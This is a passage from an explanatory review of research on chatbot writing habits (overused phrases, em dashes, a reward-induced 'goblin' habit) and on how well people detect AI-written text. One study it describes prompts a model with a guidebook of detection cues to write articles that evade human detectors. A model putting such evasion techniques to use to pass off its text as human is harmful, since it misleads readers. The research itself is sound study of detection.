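Fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, can narrow its range of likely continuations more than DPO, which trains it on preferences between responses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the narrowing at each stage in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. In the version with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning narrowed the range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, narrowing the range by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for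 fine-tuning.

### What a judge of single answers misses

A rater who sees "It's not a setback, it's a signal" once may find it thoughtful. Someone who uses the chatbot every day sees the same pattern in hundreds of answers and gets tired of it. Raters compare single answers, so the preference data doesn't record that annoyance. Hiring more raters would only measure their slight preference for the pattern more precisely. To measure the annoyance, raters would have to choose between two batches of, say, fifty answers.

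During optimisation, the reward model also scores each answer separately, so a phrase it favours raises the score as much in the thousandth answer as in the first. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues suggest in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) that this is how "rather than" became so common in chatbot prose.

Judges may miss unnecessary phrases even within a single answer. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate of human writers. Of 307 uses by the models, only 1.3% were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary, usually because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out. A rater looking for mistakes would therefore object to very few of them.

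Peng and colleagues then asked two language models to compare each original answer with a version that kept only Y. When the context offered no reason to mention X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average score of 0.630 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.519, where 0.5 is a tie. Neither model favoured the contrast noticeably more when it was needed. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also sorted the uses into necessary and unnecessary, though the researchers audited its labels.

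### "Delve" and similar words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters could be responsible for the overuse of words like "delve". They first compared two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, one from before post-training and one from after, by having each continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

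Some individual figures are unreliable. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but from a base of 0.6 per million, or only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words. "Radar" rose by about 2,600%, apparently because several abstracts were about radar. The list as a whole is more convincing because it includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots.

This comparison covers all of post-training, including stages that involve no ratings, so Juzek and Ward also tested raters directly. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of the listed words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. They then made 30 pairs of similar length, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 people there, mostly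 in Africa, and asked which version they preferred. Excluding inattentive participants left 4,039 ratings. People picked the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time, the figure used in the worked example above.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, and each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its average against 0% instead of the 50% expected from an even split. Their reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

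The experiment also excluded "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every version containing one of the 21 most notorious chatbot words, because participants might recognise the words and mark those versions down. This may have happened with "nuanced" anyway. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, people picked that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and say it needs more data. If the result holds up, it suggests raters can correct for a word only once it is well known.

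It is also unclear why raters would like such words. They may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. A popular theory is that the words are more common in the English spoken where companies hire raters, but Juzek and Ward say follow-up research hasn't confirmed it.

### The em dash and Markdown

The simplest explanation for chatbots' em dashes is that models learn from edited prose, which is full of them. According to an article from McGill University, dashes are more common in essays and articles than in most of what people read every day. This explains why a dash looks out of place in an email, but not why a model would use more dashes than the essays it learned from. Goedecke makes a similar objection in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, arguing that if chatbots used dashes as often as people do, nobody would have noticed them.

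In *The Last Fingerprint* (March 2026), Freeburg proposed that the em dash is a remnant of training on Markdown. Much training text comes from sites such as GitHub, where a row of hyphens separates sections and a single hyphen starts a list item. According to Freeburg, models learn from this that dashes mark boundaries between ideas. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops its headings and bullet points but can keep em dashes, because they are ordinary punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. As Freeburg acknowledges, the em dash isn't part of Markdown, so the hypothesis requires models to apply what they learn about hyphens to em dashes.

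Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the formatting from every model's essays. Freeburg then tested four of the models again and added a ban on em dashes. These are the results for the three that used the most, in em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Model | No restriction | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned |
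|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

Freeburg takes the dashes that remained after the Markdown ban as support for the hypothesis, but that instruction didn't mention dashes, so they could have remained whatever their origin. The Claude result seems better evidence of a link with Markdown, because a ban on formatting removed 98% of the dashes. However, the request for "flowing prose" may have changed the punctuation by itself.

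A comparison of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training is harder to reconcile with Freeburg's hypothesis. The base model produced 4 dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, while eight published essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000. After post-training, Llama produced none. The base model's low rate also counts against the edited-prose explanation. However, the comparison covers only one small model, and Freeburg admits that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a high rate can mean that post-training amplified the tendency and a low rate that post-training suppressed it. A proper test would need a model trained on text with very little Markdown.

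Goedecke favours the theory that chatbots got their em dashes from old books. Early versions of ChatGPT hardly used em dashes, and Anthropic began scanning printed books in early 2024. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar and that many of the books were old. Dashes in English peaked around 1860, at about 0.35% of words, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. But that difference is only roughly 30%, whereas GPT-4.1 used more than three times as many dashes as Freeburg's essayists. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation. He also checked whether African raters might have favoured dashes because of their local English, and found very few dashes in a collection of Nigerian texts.

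The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In an interview quoted in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he said that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. Altman made the remark offhand, and it is not documentation, but it fits the large differences in dash use between companies' models. All twelve models had probably learned from plenty of Markdown and edited prose, yet the two Llama models used no dashes. Post-training seems to determine how many dashes a chatbot uses, wherever it first learned to use them.

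### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a ChatGPT habit whose training reward the company could inspect. It reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. They became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI's staff found a pattern.

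ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", which had instructions to make "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions alone could have caused some of this, so OpenAI's staff examined the training. They compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers with creature words, which nobody had intended.

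OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. According to OpenAI, the habit spread from one setting to the other, and reuse of the model's answers may then have reinforced it. The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also increased, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

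OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered words for creatures out of its training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI eventually added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming assistant.

The goblin case is the best evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit that appears far beyond the setting where the reward applies. It also suggests that training on reused answers can pass a habit on, though OpenAI didn't test this by training a model without them. Outsiders can't check the figures, and OpenAI gives percentage increases without saying how rare mentions of goblins were to begin with. The case doesn't show that human raters liked goblins, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it built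 the Nerdy reward.

### "Rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues, who work in language technology, had grown tired of reviewing papers full of "rather than", so they counted the phrase in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 1,821 from January to September 2026. Its frequency rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became less common over the same period, so a general growth in contrasts can't fully explain the increase.

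To find out whether models write this way, the researchers gave several of them the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked for complete papers. These are the rates of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the models' first drafts:

| Writer | Papers based on 2019 abstracts | Papers based on 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-signed papers | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
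| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The first four rows cover 200 papers from each year, and the Claude rows cover about 45 of the same papers. GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase no more often than papers from 2019 did. The newer models used it heavily, even when they started from a 2019 abstract. Papers signed by people in 2026 use it at almost the same rate as Claude. We would expect this if many of those people had help from such a model, but it doesn't prove that they did.

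Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from, and marked those that annoyed them. One marked 1.6% of the uses from 2019 and 11.5% of those in a general sample from 2026. The other marked none from 2019 and 8.3% from 2026. They rarely agreed on which of the newer uses were annoying. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both. Both had expected to find the newer uses more annoying. This may have made them more alert to the phrase in general, but they couldn't apply the expectation to particular papers.

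Repetition turns these low rates into a common experience. If each use has a chance *p* of annoying a reader, a paper with *k* uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The median 2026 paper has 6 uses. If each has an 11.5% chance (*p*) of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.885^6, or about 52%. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimated that 51% of all 2026 papers contained a use that would annoy the first reader and 42% contained one that would annoy the second, compared with about 1% and zero for 2019. A rater who saw one use at a time would have accepted roughly nine out of ten of them.

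The annoying uses tended to praise the chosen option and criticise the rejected one, as in the researchers' example "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Readers also disliked disavowals, in which authors reject a stronger claim about their own work, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set of uses, the first reader marked 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses as annoying, while the second marked 21% and 5%. None of the 40 uses from 2019 in that set were disavowals, but 28% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol were.

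Two readers who hadn't taken part in the annoyance test guessed whether passages were AI-written. They suspected AI more often when a passage contained "rather than", but they did no better than chance at telling GPT's papers from those of 2019.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that post-training on preferences is the cause. In four public collections of preference data, they compared answers with and without "rather than", allowing for length. In the two collections with human raters, the odds of an answer winning were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained the phrase, which equals winning about 58% and 55% of otherwise even comparisons. In the two collections rated by a language model, the odds were 1.09 and 0.99 times as high. Answers that contain the phrase may also be better in other ways, so the raters may not have liked the phrase itself.

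A test on reward models came closer to isolating the effect of the contrast in "rather than" clauses. The researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and made two altered versions of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one with the clause replaced by another of similar length that drew no contrast. Four reward models scored the original above the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases, and above the version with the replacement clause in 67% to 71%. Much of the original's advantage therefore came from having more text, but some remained when the lengths were similar. All four reward models belong to the same family, and each sentence had only one replacement clause, so the content of that clause may have mattered as much as the missing contrast.

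Peng and colleagues' results for Mandarin suggest that such preferences vary between reward models. Three of their five clearly favoured "not X, but Y" over the same contrast in reverse order, a fourth favoured it weakly, and the fifth favoured the reverse order.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also suspected that training chatbots to be honest might encourage the phrase, since rejecting a stronger claim is an easy way to sound careful. One of the public collections allowed a partial test because its creators had added a randomly chosen instruction to each request. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest multiplied the odds that an answer would contain "rather than" by 1.15 and "not X but Y" by 1.34. It multiplied the odds of "not only X but Y", which inflates a claim, by 0.68. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the instruction caused the changes. But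 the effect on "rather than" is small, the models date from 2023, and telling a finished model to be honest is different from rewarding honesty during training.

### The contrary result from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of post-training. If preference training creates the habit, "rather than" should become more common after the DPO stage. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each version write papers from the same abstracts as the Claude models:

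| Tülu 3 version | Papers based on 2019 abstracts | Papers based on 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.21 |

There is no sign of a rise. The three versions used the phrase only 23, 21 and 26 times in all their first drafts, so the test could easily miss a modest increase, but it would have detected a jump to anything near GPT-6 Sol's rates.

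One of the four collections of preference data was Tülu 3's own. Its raters slightly favoured answers with "rather than" (the 1.09 above), but training on their choices didn't produce the habit. A slight preference in the data is therefore not enough by itself. It may also matter how strongly the developer optimises for that preference and which other rewards compete with it.

Peng and colleagues report that both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation tended to make "not X, but Y" more common in open models' Mandarin. So post-training can strengthen a corrective contrast, even though it apparently didn't do so for "rather than" in Tülu 3.

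People's choices and some reward models favour "rather than", and single comparisons can't measure the downside of repeating it. This makes the conjecture about the phrase plausible, but nobody has shown that this preference produced the high rates in recent GPT and Claude models. Zamaraeva and colleagues now attribute those rates to commercial developers' preference data and training goals, which outsiders can't inspect. As they say, a better test would need a model that overuses the phrase and whose training history is public.

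## How accurate ordinary readers are

Post-training gives chatbot prose habits that software can count, but readers with no special experience of chatbots make little use of them. In the best-known tests from before ChatGPT, these readers could not tell GPT-3's text from human text. In several newer tests, their accuracy was about 60% when the results were converted to a common measure.

### Tests from before ChatGPT

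In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues tested 780 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words, all of one type (stories, local news or recipes), and rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The AI passages came from GPT-2 for half the participants and from the newer GPT-3 for the other half.

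People correctly judged whether a human or an AI wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the AI was GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. The GPT-3 group labelled about 36% of the AI passages as AI-written, and the published figures imply that they also labelled about 35% of the human passages that way. About half of their ratings were "definitely" human or "definitely" AI.

Readers often contradicted each other when explaining their judgements. They cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as evidence both for a human author and for a machine. In one GPT-3 story, a pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son. One reader thought no machine would understand such a wish.

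Clark and colleagues then gave another 1,170 people one of three short trainings. The most effective, three practice passages with answers and explanations, raised accuracy to 55%. People who took it caught about 50% of the GPT-3 passages, compared with 36% for untrained readers, but they also wrongly flagged about 39% of the human passages as AI-generated, compared with 35%. So the training partly just made them more suspicious. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that longer practice with feedback can achieve more.

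Jakesch and colleagues got similar results from a larger group. Their six experiments had 4,600 participants, 4,000 of them in the three main ones. The profiles were only 30 to 90 words long, and the typical participant spent about 14 seconds on each. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%, even when the researchers offered a $3 bonus for at least nine correct answers out of twelve, and when they told participants after every answer whether it was correct.

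Neither study used a chatbot, so both are weaker evidence about chatbot prose than they may seem. Clark and colleagues had GPT-3 continue from three human-written examples. Jakesch and colleagues trained their models further on tens of thousands of real profiles so that the output would resemble them. The texts probably had little of the style that post-training later produced.

### How readers of the profiles went wrong

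The participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments agreed with each other slightly more often than random guessers would, so they must have shared some cues. Besides repetition, grammatical mistakes and first-person speech, these features influenced them:

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
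| Conversational words | −5.3% | −10.2% |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| Words about family | −9.0% | no clear relation |
| Greater length | −9.6% | no clear relation |

Readers were right about nonsense and conversational words, though they gave nonsense too little weight. They drew the opposite of the correct conclusion from rare word pairs, long words and contractions. A model mostly picks probable words, so a rare pair is more likely to come from a person, though it may have sounded mechanical to readers. Readers also took mentions of family as a sign of human writing, but these did not help distinguish it from AI text, because the models had learned from real profiles to mention family.

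To find out whether people could see the useful signs, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,300 other people the easier question of whether a profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. Classifying a profile as AI-generated if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive gave the right answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants who had judged authorship directly.

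This suggests that misleading cues cancelled out the useful ones. But the rule had an advantage over a single reader because it combined the opinions of two or three people per profile, and 58.8% is still low. Misleading cues therefore explain only some of the failure. Most of it was probably because a short profile contains little to notice.

Because the cues were predictable, the researchers could train software on participants' past judgements to predict which profiles people would consider human. Without changing the language models, they then generated many new profiles, scored them with this software, kept the top fifth and drew 100 of those at random for each of three new experiments.

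New participants judged these selected AI profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for human-written profiles and 51.6% for unselected AI profiles. One selected profile, supposedly by a freelancer looking for work, introduces a mother of three and grandmother of two who loves telling stories. Jakesch and colleagues call such text "more human than human". The comparison is slightly biased towards the AI, though, because the human profiles were a random sample, and the top fifth of those might have scored just as well.

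### Poems by ChatGPT

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, had written in that poet's style. The ten poets ranged from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, born in 1978. Porter and Machery used the first five poems ChatGPT produced for each poet, without choosing the best.

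When people judged whether poems were by ChatGPT or by real poets, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They called ChatGPT's poems human-written more often than the real poets' poems.

Every line rhymed in 89% of ChatGPT's poems, compared with 40% of the human poems. A reader who called every fully rhymed poem AI-generated and the rest human would have been right about 75% of the time, although it is easy to find such a rule in hindsight. If anything, the participants tended to take full rhyme as a sign of a human poet.

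A second experiment suggests why. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems on a seven-point scale. They gave the AI poems about one point more for overall quality, and also scored them higher for beauty and especially rhythm. Porter and Machery think readers expected to prefer human poems, found ChatGPT's easier to understand, and then mistook their enjoyment for evidence of a human author. When readers in the first experiment explained their answers, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, but only 29 times that an AI poem didn't. Once a statistical model accounted for readers' opinions of a poem, ChatGPT's poems were no longer more likely to seem human.

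The ratings can't establish whether the AI poems were good, because they cover only five human poems and over 90% of participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, thinks they were not. That view could be consistent with the ratings, since a banal poem may well please someone who rarely reads poetry. But for such readers, liking a poem was a bad reason to think that a person wrote it.

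### Tests on newer chatbots

*TURING* (2026) is one of the broadest recent tests, with 500 texts, half of them AI-generated, across ten genres. Its 214 participants correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text about 59% of the time, and leaned slightly towards assuming a human author.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several tests from 2025 and 2026 in which readers scored at or near chance. In one of them, 600 Mechanical Turk workers couldn't tell AI text from human text. Some of the others had only seven or eight participants, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. In a German test on the list, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

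Readers in some studies did better than guessing, despite results of about 50%. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that people judged only 49.1% of posts correctly. The score was low partly because readers tended to assume that a person had written the posts, while the published counts imply that three quarters were AI-altered, and partly because 13.2% of the answers were "don't know". People flagged 43% of the altered posts and only 22% of the human ones, so they could see some difference. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people recognised only half of the AI messages about losing weight, but they wrongly flagged only 27.5% of the human ones.

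The next table puts such results on a common scale. The last column averages the share of AI texts that people flagged and the share of human texts that they didn't. "Don't know" counts as not flagging.

| Texts and readers | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Accuracy if half the texts were AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 passages, Mechanical Turk workers | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Whole articles, readers who seldom or never wrote with chatbots | 57% | 52% | 52% |
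| Academic excerpts, lecturers | 57% | 36% | 61% |
| LinkedIn posts | 43% | 22% | 60% |
| Weight-loss messages | 50% | 27.5% | 61% |

The second row comes from Russell and colleagues. The last three rows are close to the 59% in *TURING*, but this is partly luck, because the texts and readers have so little in common.

News seems to be harder to judge. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news texts, some written by people and others by models including GPT-4o. Participants' average ratings of whether a machine had written a text differed by only 4% of a standard deviation between the human and machine texts, which could easily be chance. The paper also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, but participants judged only about two each on average, so few can have got that far.

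Most of the models in these tests are now old. The LinkedIn test included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, but only to alter posts that people had written. There seems to be no published test of ordinary readers on texts that a 2026 model wrote from scratch, so we don't know whether the 60% figure would hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In Porter and Machery's experiment, more confident answers were slightly less likely to be correct. On LinkedIn, people labelled 10.6% of AI-altered posts "definitely human" and 5.1% of human posts "definitely AI".

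### One text or two

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher average accuracy than the studies above, 87.6% across nine languages, but its 19 readers were all language-technology researchers or students with experience of AI text. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary readers because they wanted to know how well people can do at best.

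Their readers also had an easier task. In most of the tests they saw two texts, knew that a person had written exactly one of them, and had to say which. They only had to decide which text seemed more AI-like, while someone judging a single text needs some idea of how AI-like human writing can get.

A standard model of perception gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose a reader's impression of how AI-like a text is follows a bell curve, and that AI texts score *d* standard deviations higher on average than human ones. Then, with Φ as the share of a standard bell curve below a given value:

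accuracy on single texts = Φ(d ÷ 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d ÷ √2)

The first formula assumes equal numbers of AI and human texts and a reader who sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages. Someone with 60% accuracy on single texts would then get 64% of pairs right, and someone with 80% would get 88%. A reader who sees no difference (*d* = 0) gets 50% either way. Using pairs on the same topic, as most of Wang and colleagues' tests did, should help a little more because the texts don't also differ in subject matter.

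The study's own results also suggest that readers are more accurate when they compare two texts than when they judge one. It used single texts only twice, for Arabic tweets, where accuracy was 50.1%, and for summaries of Russian academic texts, where it was 80%. In the same Russian test setting, accuracy was 100% for pairs of news articles. The texts also differed, so the format can't explain the whole improvement.

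In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could call a text human, AI-generated or a mixture of the two. They chose "mixture" for 12 of 30 purely human texts and 17 of 30 purely AI-generated ones. Their overall accuracy was 19%, but because they had a third option, this figure isn't comparable to the 50% expected from guessing between two.

### Length, genre and language

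More text helps readers when it contains something to judge. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 people compared decisions in simple economic games, one by a person and the other by a language model. When they saw only the decisions, they told the two apart better than chance in just one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model always cooperated and people sometimes didn't. When the researchers added written justifications, people did better than chance in all but one game. But among the short profiles that Jakesch and colleagues tested, the longer ones were no easier to identify, and whole articles did little to help Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers.

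Genre can make a larger difference. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein and colleagues (2024) tested 203 people on text from GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues list the results as 57% accuracy for news and 78% for social media comments. Comments are usually shorter than news articles, so length can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that people write comments casually, so an early chatbot's polite paragraphs would stand out, whereas a news article is supposed to sound polished and impersonal whoever writes it.

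Genres are hard to rank by difficulty. *TURING* reports that structured and factual formats were easier than complex ones, but Wang and colleagues found encyclopedia text among the hardest, which they attribute to the amount of Wikipedia in models' training data. Their Vietnamese reader got 50.7% on pairs of Wikipedia texts and 80.3% on pairs of news articles. Their readers did very well on news in several languages, while ordinary readers in *Can Humans Tell?* saw no difference. Experienced readers may notice signs in news articles that ordinary readers miss.

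The same pair of Vietnamese scores shows why comparisons between languages are risky. Wang and colleagues' averages were lower for Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese than for Chinese or English, but the Kazakh texts were all from Wikipedia, and the English texts were all peer reviews judged by one person. The apparent differences between languages may be due to genre or to one reader's ability.

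### Newer models aren't always harder to spot

Readers' accuracy fell from 57.9% with GPT-2 to 49.9% with GPT-3, which suggests that AI text becomes harder to recognise as models improve. *LLM or Human?* (2026) claims this about models in general. It may hold for base models, which get better at continuing text as a person would, but chatbots are different because post-training can move a capable model further from human prose.

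A model's size and release date are poor predictors of whether readers will recognise its text as AI-generated. In the LinkedIn test, people flagged posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than posts altered by a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters, with all four prompts. One of Wang and colleagues' Italian readers picked out the human news article in 88% of pairs when the AI text came from a small model adapted to Italian, and in 99.7% and 100% when it came from the far larger Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o, respectively. For Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to spot than a small Qwen model in most dialects.

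### What readers have outside the laboratory

Participants in these tests almost always judge writing by strangers. Someone reading a message from a friend, or an essay by a student they have taught for a year, can compare it with earlier writing. That should help, but none of these tests measured whether it does. The closest evidence comes from Porter and Machery, who found that people who knew their assigned poet's work better were no more accurate, although those who had already seen one of the poems did slightly better. But knowing a famous poet's work a little is quite different from knowing how a colleague writes emails.

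Outside the laboratory, readers may also find evidence that has nothing to do with style. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied Amazon reviews in which buyers complained about AI-written books. Some buyers had noticed pasted chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Tests of prose style exclude this evidence, so they may underestimate how often people catch careless use of AI.

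Participants in a detection test know that some of the texts may be AI-written, but people opening their email usually aren't thinking about it. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 American adults judged senders by their AI-generated messages, such as an apology. One group was told nothing about who or what had written the messages, as in everyday life, and most of them didn't suspect AI. Someone who can identify 60% of texts correctly in a test may therefore rarely consider whether a message they receive is AI-written.

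## How frequent chatbot users and trained readers do better

Some readers score far above the 60% or so typical of ordinary readers. In their first round of tests, Russell and colleagues found five people who on average caught 92.7% of a chatbot's articles and rarely mistook a human-written one for AI. All five regularly used chatbots for writing or editing. People without that background can also improve. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) report that readers became noticeably more accurate within 20 trials if they were told after each answer whether it was right.

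### Five rounds of articles

Russell and colleagues collected 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, including *The New York Times*, *National Geographic* and *Reader's Digest*. For each one, they gave a chatbot the title, subtitle, section, publication and a target length, and asked it to write an article. The human and AI articles therefore covered the same topics, and both sets averaged a little over 700 words.

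Readers judged the 300 articles, half of them written by AI, in five rounds of 60. They didn't see the titles, which would have given the pairs away, and weren't told which answers were right. For each article, they chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph.

GPT-4o wrote the AI articles for the first round, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote new articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The fourth round used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released while the tests were under way. Before the fifth round, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers $45 each for a list of the signs they looked for, and combined the lists into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook to o1-pro with some sample articles and told it to write articles that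 would fool anyone using the guidebook.

This table shows the share of AI articles each reader caught, with the share of human articles wrongly flagged in brackets. Individual scores are rounded to whole percentages, but the averages are based on the unrounded scores.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
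| Annotator 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Annotator 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Annotator 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Annotator 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Average | 92.7% (3.3%) | 94.0% (10.0%) | 94.7% (4.0%) | 79.3% (3.3%) | 74.0% (7.3%) |
| Majority of the five | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

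The majority of readers misjudged only one of the 300 articles, mistaking an o1-pro article for human writing. Individual readers were much less reliable, especially in the last two rounds.

### Choosing the readers

Only one of the first five people Russell and colleagues hired was one of these readers. This was Annotator 1, who edited chatbot text every day. The other four either didn't use chatbots or used them only for other tasks. They did little better than chance, identifying 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-generated, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

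Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like Annotator 1. They recruited ten people with a professional background in writing or editing who often used chatbots and had edited their output. The recruits first judged five articles that had fooled at least three of the original group. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first round, where four of them reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60.

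The first-round average slightly overstates the five annotators' skill, because nobody who scored below 54 could count towards it. Annotator 3 scored exactly 54. The later rounds are a fairer test because they used new articles, and in the second and third the five still caught about 94% of the AI text. Their skill was real, but they were also the best five of eleven people with this kind of experience. The other six didn't qualify, though five of those six had failed a first test with unusually hard articles.

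Russell and colleagues wanted to find out the best that people can do, so they did not look for similarly skilled readers among people who never use chatbots. They accept that some of those people may also be good at spotting AI-generated text. Comparing five selected readers with four unselected ones therefore probably exaggerates the difference that experience makes.

The paper also gives two slightly different false positive rates for each group in the first round. For the frequent users, the rate is 4.0% in the table and 3.3% in the text. For the other four, it is 51.7% in the table and 52.5% in the text. Each difference is equivalent to one label. The frequent users' individual results average 3.3%, so that figure is probably correct.

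### What the frequent users noticed

Russell and colleagues developed categories by hand, then used GPT-4o to sort the five readers' explanations into them. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of the explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, and quotations in 22.3%.

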